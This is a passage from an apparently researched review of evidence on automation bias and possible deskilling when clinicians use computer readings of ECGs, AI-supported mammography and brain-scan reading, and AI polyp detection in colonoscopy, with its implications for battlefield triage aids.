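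Machine readings also help people who aren't doctors. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues tested 892 people, including medical students and nurses, in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (2023). With the machine's report, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points and each ECG took 52 seconds less to read. Nurses improved by 16 points and cardiology trainees by 11. However, everyone read the ECGs first without the report and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

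Showing clinicians how certain the machine is may not help them decide when to trust it. In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues asked 91 clinicians to decide whether each of 36 ECGs showed STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment to reopen an artery. Ambulance staff and other prehospital practitioners were the largest group. Most of the ECGs came with an invented percentage showing how certain the machine was of a STEMI. A high percentage roughly halved the odds of a correct answer compared with no percentage.

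Knoery and colleagues nevertheless concluded that displaying a certainty score improved accuracy overall, although by their own counts participants were right on 74% of readings with a score and 79% without one. The counts also suggest that each level of certainty appeared on a different set of eight to ten ECGs, so the ECGs with high scores may simply have been harder. The study is a reason to test certainty scores before putting them on a medic's tablet, but it can't show whether they help or harm.

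### Wrong readings in ordinary clinics

Lindow and colleagues looked for the consequences of wrong diagnoses in real patients at 31 primary care centers in southern Sweden. They collected every adult ECG from the first half of 2016 that the software had labeled as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two abnormal rhythms that raise the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat both with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

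The software had labeled 988 patients as having atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, and specialists who re-read the ECGs found that 89 of these patients had neither. The label "atrial fibrillation" was wrong 7% of the time and "atrial flutter" 34% of the time. Extra heartbeats, which make a normal rhythm irregular, caused about half the errors. In one case, the software misread the movement of a patient's left leg as flutter waves.

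The records of 77 of the 89 patients included the primary care doctor's own interpretation. Doctors had corrected the machine's error in 41 of these cases and accepted it in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None had a major bleed on record, and five later received the correct diagnosis. In all nine cases where the doctor asked a cardiologist, the cardiologist caught the error, but a medic under fire will rarely have anyone to ask.

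Hospital doctors seem to catch more of these errors. Lindow and colleagues cite two hospital studies of the same rhythms in which doctors left 24% and 15% of the wrong readings uncorrected, compared with 47% in the Swedish clinics. The difference may reflect skill, but the studies used different software and patients.

The Swedish figures do not measure automation bias directly. Several of the false readings were hard to detect, and nobody knows how many of the 36 doctors would have made the same mistake if the ECG had been printed without the software's reading. The researchers also collected only ECGs that the software had labeled abnormal, so they could not count omission errors.

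### Why few corrections do not prove bias

A far larger study, *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025), counted how often physicians changed the machine's report on 159,630 ECGs recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. They deleted "anterior infarct", a sign of damage to the front of the heart, from 45% of the reports that contained it. The share they changed rose from 42% in 2011–12 to 48% before falling to 18% in 2023.

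The fall could mean that physicians became complacent. It could also mean that the software improved, as Chiu and colleagues think likely, since reports from newer versions needed fewer changes. The rate of changes depends on both:

rate of changes = m·d + (1 − m)·f

Here *m* is the share of reports that the machine gets wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that physicians correct, and *f* is the share of correct reports that they change anyway. Suppose *f* is zero. If the machine is wrong on 20% of ECGs and physicians correct 90% of its errors, they change 18% of reports. If it is wrong on 40% and they correct only 45% of its errors, they also change 18%. The rate of changes can therefore be the same whether physicians catch most of the machine's errors or miss more than half of them.

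A high rate of changes proves little either, because Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a change. To measure bias, they would have needed independent experts to re-read the ECGs, as in Sweden, and some unaided readings for comparison.

The same problem affects their comparison by experience. The share of reports that physicians changed did not rise steadily with experience. It was 25% for those with less than 15 years' experience, 42% for those with 16 to 23 years, and 28% for those with more than 36 years. The low rate in the least experienced group fits the idea that junior doctors defer more to the machine, but the groups may also have read different kinds of ECG. A unit that logged how often its medics overrode a triage aid would face the same difficulties.

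### How accurate the machines are now

Conventional ECG software still makes many errors. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) compared one device's readings with those of cardiologists for 526 adults with heart complaints. The device misread about 39% of the ECGs, missing real abnormalities about as often as it reported false ones. It misread 46% of ECGs from people aged 60 or over, compared with 32% from younger patients.

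That error rate is much higher than the 9% in Sweden because Kraik and colleagues checked the whole report, while Lindow and colleagues checked only whether the software was right when it made either of two particular diagnoses. Performance can also differ for a single urgent diagnosis. Chiu and colleagues cite a study in which a commercial program identified only 63% of STEMIs.

People also misread ECGs. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis in which median accuracy was 42% for medical students and 75% for cardiologists. Chiu and colleagues cite a comparison in which the median accuracy of several popular machines was about 6% below cardiologists'. A machine can therefore be less accurate than a specialist but much more accurate than the person using it, which is why the students and nurses gained so much from it.

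As in triage, measured accuracy also depends on what counts as the right answer. According to *Automated ECG Interpretation*, a 1991 European comparison found that ECG programs built on cardiologists' rules agreed better with a panel of cardiologists, while programs built on statistics from patients agreed better with the patients' clinical diagnoses.

Newer systems use neural networks, which learn patterns from large collections of ECGs instead of following written rules. Chiu and colleagues conclude that these systems can be more accurate than conventional software and can match experts at detecting abnormalities. In one hospital comparison they cite, a neural network's reports were closer to the physicians' final versions than those from standard commercial software, and needed fewer major edits.

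Neural networks can also detect conditions that doctors do not normally diagnose from an ECG, such as high blood potassium. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes human readers as poorly equipped to see the subtle patterns. This weakens the usual safeguard of having a doctor check the result. A doctor can check a claim of atrial fibrillation by looking for the missing waves, but when a network finds disease in a tracing that appears normal, the doctor has nothing to look for and would need another test, such as a blood test. A triage aid that predicted hidden bleeding from a casualty's pulse signal could put a medic in the same position, with no laboratory nearby.

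### Has anyone measured a loss of skill?

No study appears to have followed clinicians over several years to see whether using automated readings made them worse at reading ECGs unaided. The experiments with right and wrong advice measured only its immediate effect, so they are evidence of automation bias but did not test for deskilling.

In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study, some clinicians feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation" if AI simply supplied the diagnosis, and that juniors trained with such systems would lack certain skills. Others thought AI could teach ECG reading by highlighting the relevant part of the tracing. These are informed opinions about what might happen. The worry about juniors is mostly about never-skilling, which means not acquiring a skill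 in the first place.

Some findings that suggest lost skill can be explained without automation. *Assessment of electrocardiogram interpretation competency among healthcare professionals and students*, a study at an Iranian medical university, found that people with more work experience were worse at reading ECGs. It did not link this to automation, and it cites other studies that found the opposite. Experienced staff may have trained differently or may rarely read ECGs in their jobs. Bojsen, Räder and colleagues (2015), in *The acquisition and retention of ECG interpretation skills*, studied how well people retain what they learn from an online course, which concerns skill decay in general rather than the effect of automation.

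The low unaided scores in Brno are similarly ambiguous. The doctors trained when machine readings were already common, which may have kept them from learning to read ECGs well. But ECGs are also difficult to read, and the doctors may have had too little teaching. Nobody can separate these causes without scores from similar doctors who trained without machine readings.

Such a comparison group is now hard to find because printed diagnoses are so common. Researchers could create one by hiding the machine's reading from some trainees until they had recorded their own, then testing everyone unaided each year. For triage aids, the military could still measure medics' unaided performance for comparison before the first tablets arrive.

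## How often do wrong AI suggestions mislead radiologists?

In experiments, wrong AI suggestions often mislead radiologists, especially the least experienced. Experienced radiologists do better, but in a recent test they caught 71% of a set of cancers on their own and only 39% when using an AI that had missed them. Nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary practice, where AI errors are much rarer than in these tests. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, so the benefit of the AI seems to have outweighed any harm from its mistakes.

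### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on a standard scale called BI-RADS, from 1 (normal) to 5 (probably cancer). The grade guides whether the woman has a biopsy, an early repeat scan or her next routine screening. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a grade that an AI system had supposedly suggested but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

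The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

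These are some of the largest drops in the literature, but they don't measure the harm from wrong suggestions alone. As in the Brno ECG experiment, each drop combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and the radiologists never graded the same mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced group would have graded half of the 12 correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points. If they would have graded only a quarter correctly, the reduction was about five points. Radiologists can also choose a wrong category other than the one the AI suggested.

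The cases where the suggested category was too high show more directly that the suggestions influenced the radiologists. Inexperienced radiologists followed these suggestions more than the others did, averaging 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

The experiment also differed from clinical practice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, that the system was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. It is hard to know which way these differences bias the result. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, but they might also trust a product more after months without a noticeable mistake.

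Dratsch suggested several safeguards in the press release, including showing the AI's confidence level and making users feel accountable. The earlier evidence for both is weak. Accountability had no significant effect on pilots, and the ECG study of certainty scores could not show whether the scores help.

### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested commercial AI software in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan both with and without the software, at least four weeks apart, so the study can separate the software's harms from its benefits. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

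The three least experienced readers had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less. Out of 30 judgments about the falsely marked places, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 without the software and only 7 with it. The number of times they recommended a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. Among the three moderately experienced readers, the number of certain judgments fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. Among the three very experienced readers, it was 19 with and without the software.

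The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the other two groups found nearly all of them without it. Taking the software away from the inexperienced readers would have prevented some unnecessary scans, but they would have missed more aneurysms.

False alarms may matter more in practice because aneurysms are uncommon. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have one, and that the software detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy patients. Out of 1,000 patients, it would flag about 18 who have an aneurysm and 162 who don't, so only about one alarm in ten would be real, although Kim and colleagues report one in nine. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an alarm they didn't believe, because of the legal risk of ignoring it.

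### Wrong risk estimates and the choice of treatment

In Southern and Arnsten's ECG experiment, a false machine reading affected treatment more than interpretation. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, looked for a similar pattern in breast imaging. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half of the estimates each resident saw were deliberately wrong. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

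Wrong estimates reduced accuracy most among the ten residents in their first three years. They chose the right plan in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong, and their accuracy on the BI-RADS category fell from 57% to 39%. When a wrong estimate made a cancer seem less likely, they chose the right plan 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

Residents sometimes interpreted the findings correctly but still followed the AI on what to do. In 93 readings, a resident chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate. In 18 of these (about one in five), the resident's plan matched the wrong estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees tend to judge independently when they categorize a case but defer to the AI when they decide on treatment.

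The study's totals don't show that treatment is generally the weaker point. In the 150 readings with a wrong estimate, residents chose the right plan 101 times. They chose the right category 93 times, but 18 of those readings had the wrong plan, so at most 75 had both right. Residents therefore chose the right plan despite choosing the wrong category in at least 26 readings, more than the 18 with the right category but the wrong plan. The paper reports a much lower figure for this group, 4.3%, which is hard to reconcile with its totals.

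The residents also read descriptions instead of images, so they didn't have to find the abnormality. As in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the comparison was between right and wrong advice, with no readings done without advice.

### Cancers that the AI doesn't mark

The radiologists in the aneurysm study worried little about aneurysms the software might miss, because many assumed its makers had designed it to catch nearly everything. The study didn't test whether this led to omission errors, but research on mammography software had found signs of such errors two decades earlier.

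That older software, known as computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots on a mammogram and left the interpretation to the reader. It placed about two marks on an average case, most of them false alarms. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, many of which they chose because the software had failed to mark them correctly. Twenty British readers judged the cases with the software's marks, and another 19 judged them without. The table shows the share of cancers for which readers would have recalled the woman for further tests.

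| Cancers | Readers with software | Readers without software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 not marked at all | 21% | 46% |

The 25-point gap on unmarked cancers probably overstates the effect. The researchers added the second group after seeing the first group's surprisingly low scores, so they couldn't assign readers at random. The readers with software also did nine points worse on cancers it marked correctly, where it should have helped. They may have been slightly weaker readers, or more reluctant to recall women. If that also explains nine points of the gap on unmarked cancers, the missing marks account for about 16. The researchers also judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, but the gap on unmarked cancers was still 21 points without them.

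Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could cause an error in two ways. A reader might stop searching too soon, or might see something ambiguous and take the lack of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. The second reaction is partly rational, because when software marks most normal cases, the absence of any marks is some information. All 20 readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that the new cases were different.

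Much newer software seems to have a similar effect. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, again with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also fixed their eyes on slightly fewer points per second.

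False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. Readers working without AI correctly cleared 21% of the normal mammograms that the AI had marked. They cleared 39% when they could see the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI's marks had suspicion scores of 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

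Alternatively, readers may simply have recalled fewer women in the second round, which always used AI. That would raise their accuracy on normal mammograms and lower it on cancers. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. A general change between rounds would not easily explain that.

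### A trial in which AI helped overall

The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening program. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results on 105,915 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists in this group looked at each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them.

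According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI cut their reading by 44%. Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening is due, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This difference could be chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI made interval cancers much more common, and AI did not. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

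The gain may be less valuable than it appears. The rates and group sizes imply that radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they grew slowly and would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives a more optimistic assessment because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

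Automation bias could have occurred despite this favorable result. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in a separate study, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 45% of interval cancers. The next table applies those rates to 100 cancers from MASAI's standard group, of which screening found about 74.

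| | AI gives top score | AI gives lower score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists find it without AI | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Radiologists miss it without AI | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The AI could draw attention to 12 cancers radiologists would otherwise miss, and could falsely reassure them about ten they would otherwise find. If false reassurance made them miss five of those ten, roughly the proportion in the study by Taib and colleagues, the AI would need to lead them to at least six of the 12 for them to find more cancers overall. This is only an illustration, since it combines two groups of women and counts every score below 10 as a miss by the AI, although the AI may still mark a suspicious spot on those mammograms.

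The same figures suggest that a radiologist would see a cancer with a lower AI score only once or twice in every 1,000 mammograms, whereas the AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 mammograms in the eye-tracking study. Mistakes as rare as one or two in 1,000 can't do much harm in total, but they also give radiologists few chances to learn that the AI makes them.

MASAI compared two complete screening procedures, so its results can't show how many individual readers the AI misled. In the AI-supported procedure, radiologists first looked at the images without the AI's marks, and a second reader checked the riskiest cases. Other programs go further and hide the AI's result from the radiologists altogether. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram this way, and a high AI score could send the mammogram to a conference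 for discussion.

A medic would have fewer safeguards, and urgent cases would be far more common than cancers are in screening. If 12 of 40 casualties were urgent and a triage aid missed a quarter of them, the medic would face three misses in one incident.

### Does experience protect?

Experience seems to protect radiologists fairly well against wrong suggestions they can see and check. It is less clear that experience protects them when the AI marks nothing.

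The three studies of visible suggestions all found that wrong suggestions misled more experienced readers less, though by different amounts. Very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues chose the right category for fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study showed no measurable effect, but there were only three of them. In the breast-imaging simulation, fourth- and fifth-year residents chose the right plan in 91% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 89% when it was wrong. Their median confidence in the estimate, on a five-point scale, was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for junior residents.

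Surprisingly, fourth-year residents resisted wrong advice almost completely, while fully trained radiologists in the mammography experiment did not. The residents' simulation may have been easier because its written cases already described the important findings. The fourth-year residents had also all completed a breast imaging rotation, so practice at the particular task may matter more than years in the profession.

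Experienced radiologists still made omission errors in the eye-tracking study. The study included no beginners, who might have done even worse. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an accompanying editorial, also noticed that experienced readers judged the false alarms well but were vulnerable when the AI missed a cancer.

An older analysis suggests that computer-aided detection may harm the best readers most. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) re-examined a trial in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the software. The original researchers had found no significant effect on average. But the six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 hardest cancers when they used the software, which had correctly marked only four of those cancers. The other 44 readers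 found 1.6 points more of the 45 easier cancers when they used it.

That result should be treated with caution because six readers and 15 cancers give only 90 readings, so a drop of 14.5 points is about 13 decisions. The researchers also chose the cutoffs for grouping readers and cancers after seeing the data. They picked out the best readers using the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so some of the six may have done well in those readings by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to how many cancers they found.

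The contrast between visible suggestions and missing marks fits Skitka's finding that people often make mistakes because they don't look. Expertise can help a radiologist recognize that a marked spot is harmless, but it helps little with a part of the image they never examine. A triage aid that only raised alarms could create the same problem, because a medic might pass over casualties it didn't flag.

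Medics sort few real casualties in peacetime, so they may also have less of the experience that protected radiologists. Even radiologists might lose some of that protection if relying on AI weakened their skills, but none of these experiments tracked their unaided performance over months of routine AI use.

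## Do endoscopists get worse at finding polyps after using AI?

Endoscopists might get worse at finding polyps after using AI, but the evidence conflicts. In a Polish study, experienced endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after their clinics introduced AI than before. Larger studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline, although the Norwegian results don't rule out a modest one. None of the three studies followed a comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so nobody knows how much of the Polish decline the AI caused.

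In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling the tube back. The aim is to find polyps, which are growths on the lining, and remove them before any turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyzes the video live and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Patients whose endoscopists have a high ADR are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later or die of it. But ADR also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas, which complicates any comparison of ADR over time.

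### What changes while the software is on

Computer-aided detection (CADe) helps endoscopists find more adenomas. In one of the largest tests, the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system randomly selected some of its facilities to receive the software. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it. Endoscopists gained about equally whatever their starting ADR or years of experience, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

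The extra adenomas that endoscopists find with AI tend to be tiny. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, describes a meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials in which computer-aided detection (CADe) raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 20% in relative terms, mainly through growths of a few millimeters. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 routine colonoscopies. With AI, endoscopists found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, in 5.6% of patients, compared with 5.7% without it.

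CADe can also lead endoscopists to remove harmless growths. In the meta-analysis, those using it removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which rarely become cancer. The VA trial found no clear increase in the removal of harmless tissue, so the effect may depend on how endoscopists use the software. Still, half of the 124 VA endoscopists who answered a survey thought it raised too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

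CADe software gave 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy in some studies, most of them brief, according to Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) in *When AI Meets Expertise*. They interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about how much of the searching they left to the software. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert. Those in mid-career mostly searched for themselves and used the software as a safety net, while most late-career endoscopists found it distracting and stopped using it. None of the 13 relied on it alone. Thirteen interviews can't establish how common these habits are, but they raise a problem for studies of deskilling, because an endoscopist who ignores the software has little reason to get worse without it.

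CADe may also change where endoscopists look. In an experiment reported in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), the software detected polyps faster than people did, but using it didn't make people react any faster. With the software, they mistook normal lining for polyps more often, and their eyes traveled a shorter distance. Mammography readers in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study also looked around slightly less with AI.

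Looking around the screen less could lead endoscopists to miss adenomas. In a randomized trial that GI & Hepatology News reported in *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, 18 endoscopists used an eye tracker that monitored whether they were looking at the outer parts of the screen. ADR was 53.3% with this guidance and 39.2% without it, which suggests that endoscopists miss many adenomas because they aren't looking at the part of the screen where the adenomas appear. The trial didn't involve CADe, so it can't show that the software's effect on gaze causes missed adenomas.

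Endoscopists who get used to waiting for a CADe box to appear might keep waiting when the software is off. Testing this requires results from colonoscopies done without it.

### The Polish decline

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined this question at four Polish clinics that had joined a trial of computer-aided detection (CADe) in cancer screening. From late 2021, the clinics' equipment automatically switched the software on for some dates and off for others. The same schedule applied when these endoscopists examined patients who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy.

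The researchers compared this second group's unaided colonoscopies from the period of about three months before CADe arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after CADe arrived, when endoscopists were still getting used to it. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

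Before CADe, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), about 39 fewer patients than they would have at the earlier rate. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. The missing adenomas may therefore mostly have been small ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But advanced adenomas are so uncommon that the confidence interval for the change, −0.03 to 0.03, includes a fall of nearly half.

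### Could something else explain it?

Differences between the patients in the two periods don't obviously explain the decline. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but its median age was three years lower, which would tend to reduce ADR. Adjusting for age and sex only changed the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.69. The age adjustment was crude, since it only divided patients into those under 60 and those 60 or older. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

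The waiting list is one likely source of such differences. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the later period, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients might have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas.

The suspension also complicates the argument about workload. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that tired or hurried endoscopists might have missed more polyps. But those totals exclude screening, so if the additional colonoscopies replaced screening ones, the endoscopists' total workload may have grown much less than that. Withdrawal times would help show whether they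 were hurrying, but the researchers didn't have them.

Seasonal variation, which Sánchez lists among the possible explanations, is harder to assess. The study compared only two periods, the earlier running through the autumn and the later through the winter. Figures for the same clinics a year earlier, or for similar clinics without CADe, would have helped.

The ADR with the software switched on is the hardest result to explain by deskilling. In an earlier randomized trial, the same software had raised ADR by about 20% in relative terms. If nothing else had changed in Poland, ADR with CADe should have been about 34% (28.4% × 1.2). It was 25.3%, which is lower than the unaided rate of 28.4% before CADe was introduced.

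Dividing 25.3% by 1.2 gives 21%, close to the 22.4% that endoscopists achieved unaided in the same months. Both figures are about what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if something else about the clinics had made adenomas harder to find. Deskilling could also explain them if endoscopists had become less vigilant both with and without the software. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

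Budzyń and colleagues interpret the 25.3% differently, suggesting that randomized trials have overstated CADe's benefit because using it made endoscopists worse at the unaided colonoscopies that served as the comparison. The VA trial is evidence that this doesn't fully explain the benefit, since CADe still raised ADR there compared with separate facilities that didn't have the software.

The decline also varied greatly between clinics. ADR fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two clinics where it had been highest, and the study's totals imply that it fell by only about 4 and 1 points at the other two. Similarly, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain why the best performers' rates fell furthest. It could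 explain the fall in the average only if results across the whole earlier period happened to be unusually good.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if CADe did cause the decline, the endoscopists may have changed their habits rather than lost a skill. Osmani suggested this explanation, doubting that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

The amount of AI use supports his doubt. In the later period, the 19 endoscopists did 734 of the counted colonoscopies with AI, about 39 each. They also used AI in some colonoscopies that the researchers excluded, and perhaps in some screening ones. They did the other 47% of the counted colonoscopies without AI. Deskilling in the strict sense comes from lack of practice, and these doctors were still practicing regularly.

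Budzyń and colleagues describe the possible mechanism as a loss of motivation, focus and responsibility. This is closer to the complacency that psychologists have studied in people who monitor automated systems. In a reply to letters about their paper, they compared it with the decline of manual flying skills among airline pilots and called their study hypothesis-generating.

One of those letters, by Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025, under the same title as the original paper), offers a more favorable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". They argue that when software reliably looks for polyps, endoscopists may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining or judging which growths matter. That would be harmless, or even useful, as long as clinics preserve the skills that endoscopists need when the software fails. The Polish data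 don't show such a gain, but the researchers didn't measure how thoroughly endoscopists exposed the lining.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov argue nearly the opposite in the same exchange. They think endoscopists who use CADe may be looking for its markings instead of polyps, and they point out that current software doesn't warn an endoscopist who has exposed too little of the lining or withdrawn the tube too quickly. They also worry about sessile serrated lesions, a flatter kind of growth that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues didn't count them in ADR, and agreed in their reply that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions.

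### The Japanese study

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese center for three years. The center installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms, so endoscopists regularly worked both with and without it. To make the groups comparable, the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

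The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which is a running total of how far results depart from an expected rate. In its simplest form, the total after *n* patients is:

S = (x₁ − p) + (x₂ − p) + … + (xₙ − p)

Here *x* is 1 if the endoscopist finds an adenoma and 0 if not, and *p* is the expected detection rate. If *p* is 25%, the total goes up by 0.75 for each patient in whom the endoscopist finds an adenoma and down by 0.25 for each of the others. The total rises while the endoscopist's detection rate is above *p* and falls while it is below.

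Endoscopists whose ADR was 25% or higher before CADe improved over time at unaided colonoscopy, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

This is better evidence than the Polish study on long exposure, but it doesn't rule out harm. Endoscopists can improve over three years for many reasons, and without a group that never used CADe, nobody can tell whether the stronger ones would have improved even more or whether the weaker ones would have improved at all. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it came from a single center, that the center's beginners were not included, and that developers of the software were on the research team. (The editorial also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong, since everyone in that study was experienced.)

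Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that in the same data, endoscopists had found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers without CADe than with it. They suggested that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. This would be harm that occurs while the software is on, not deskilling, but it would also mean that a stable adenoma detection rate (ADR) can hide a decline in finding large adenomas and cancers, which matter most.

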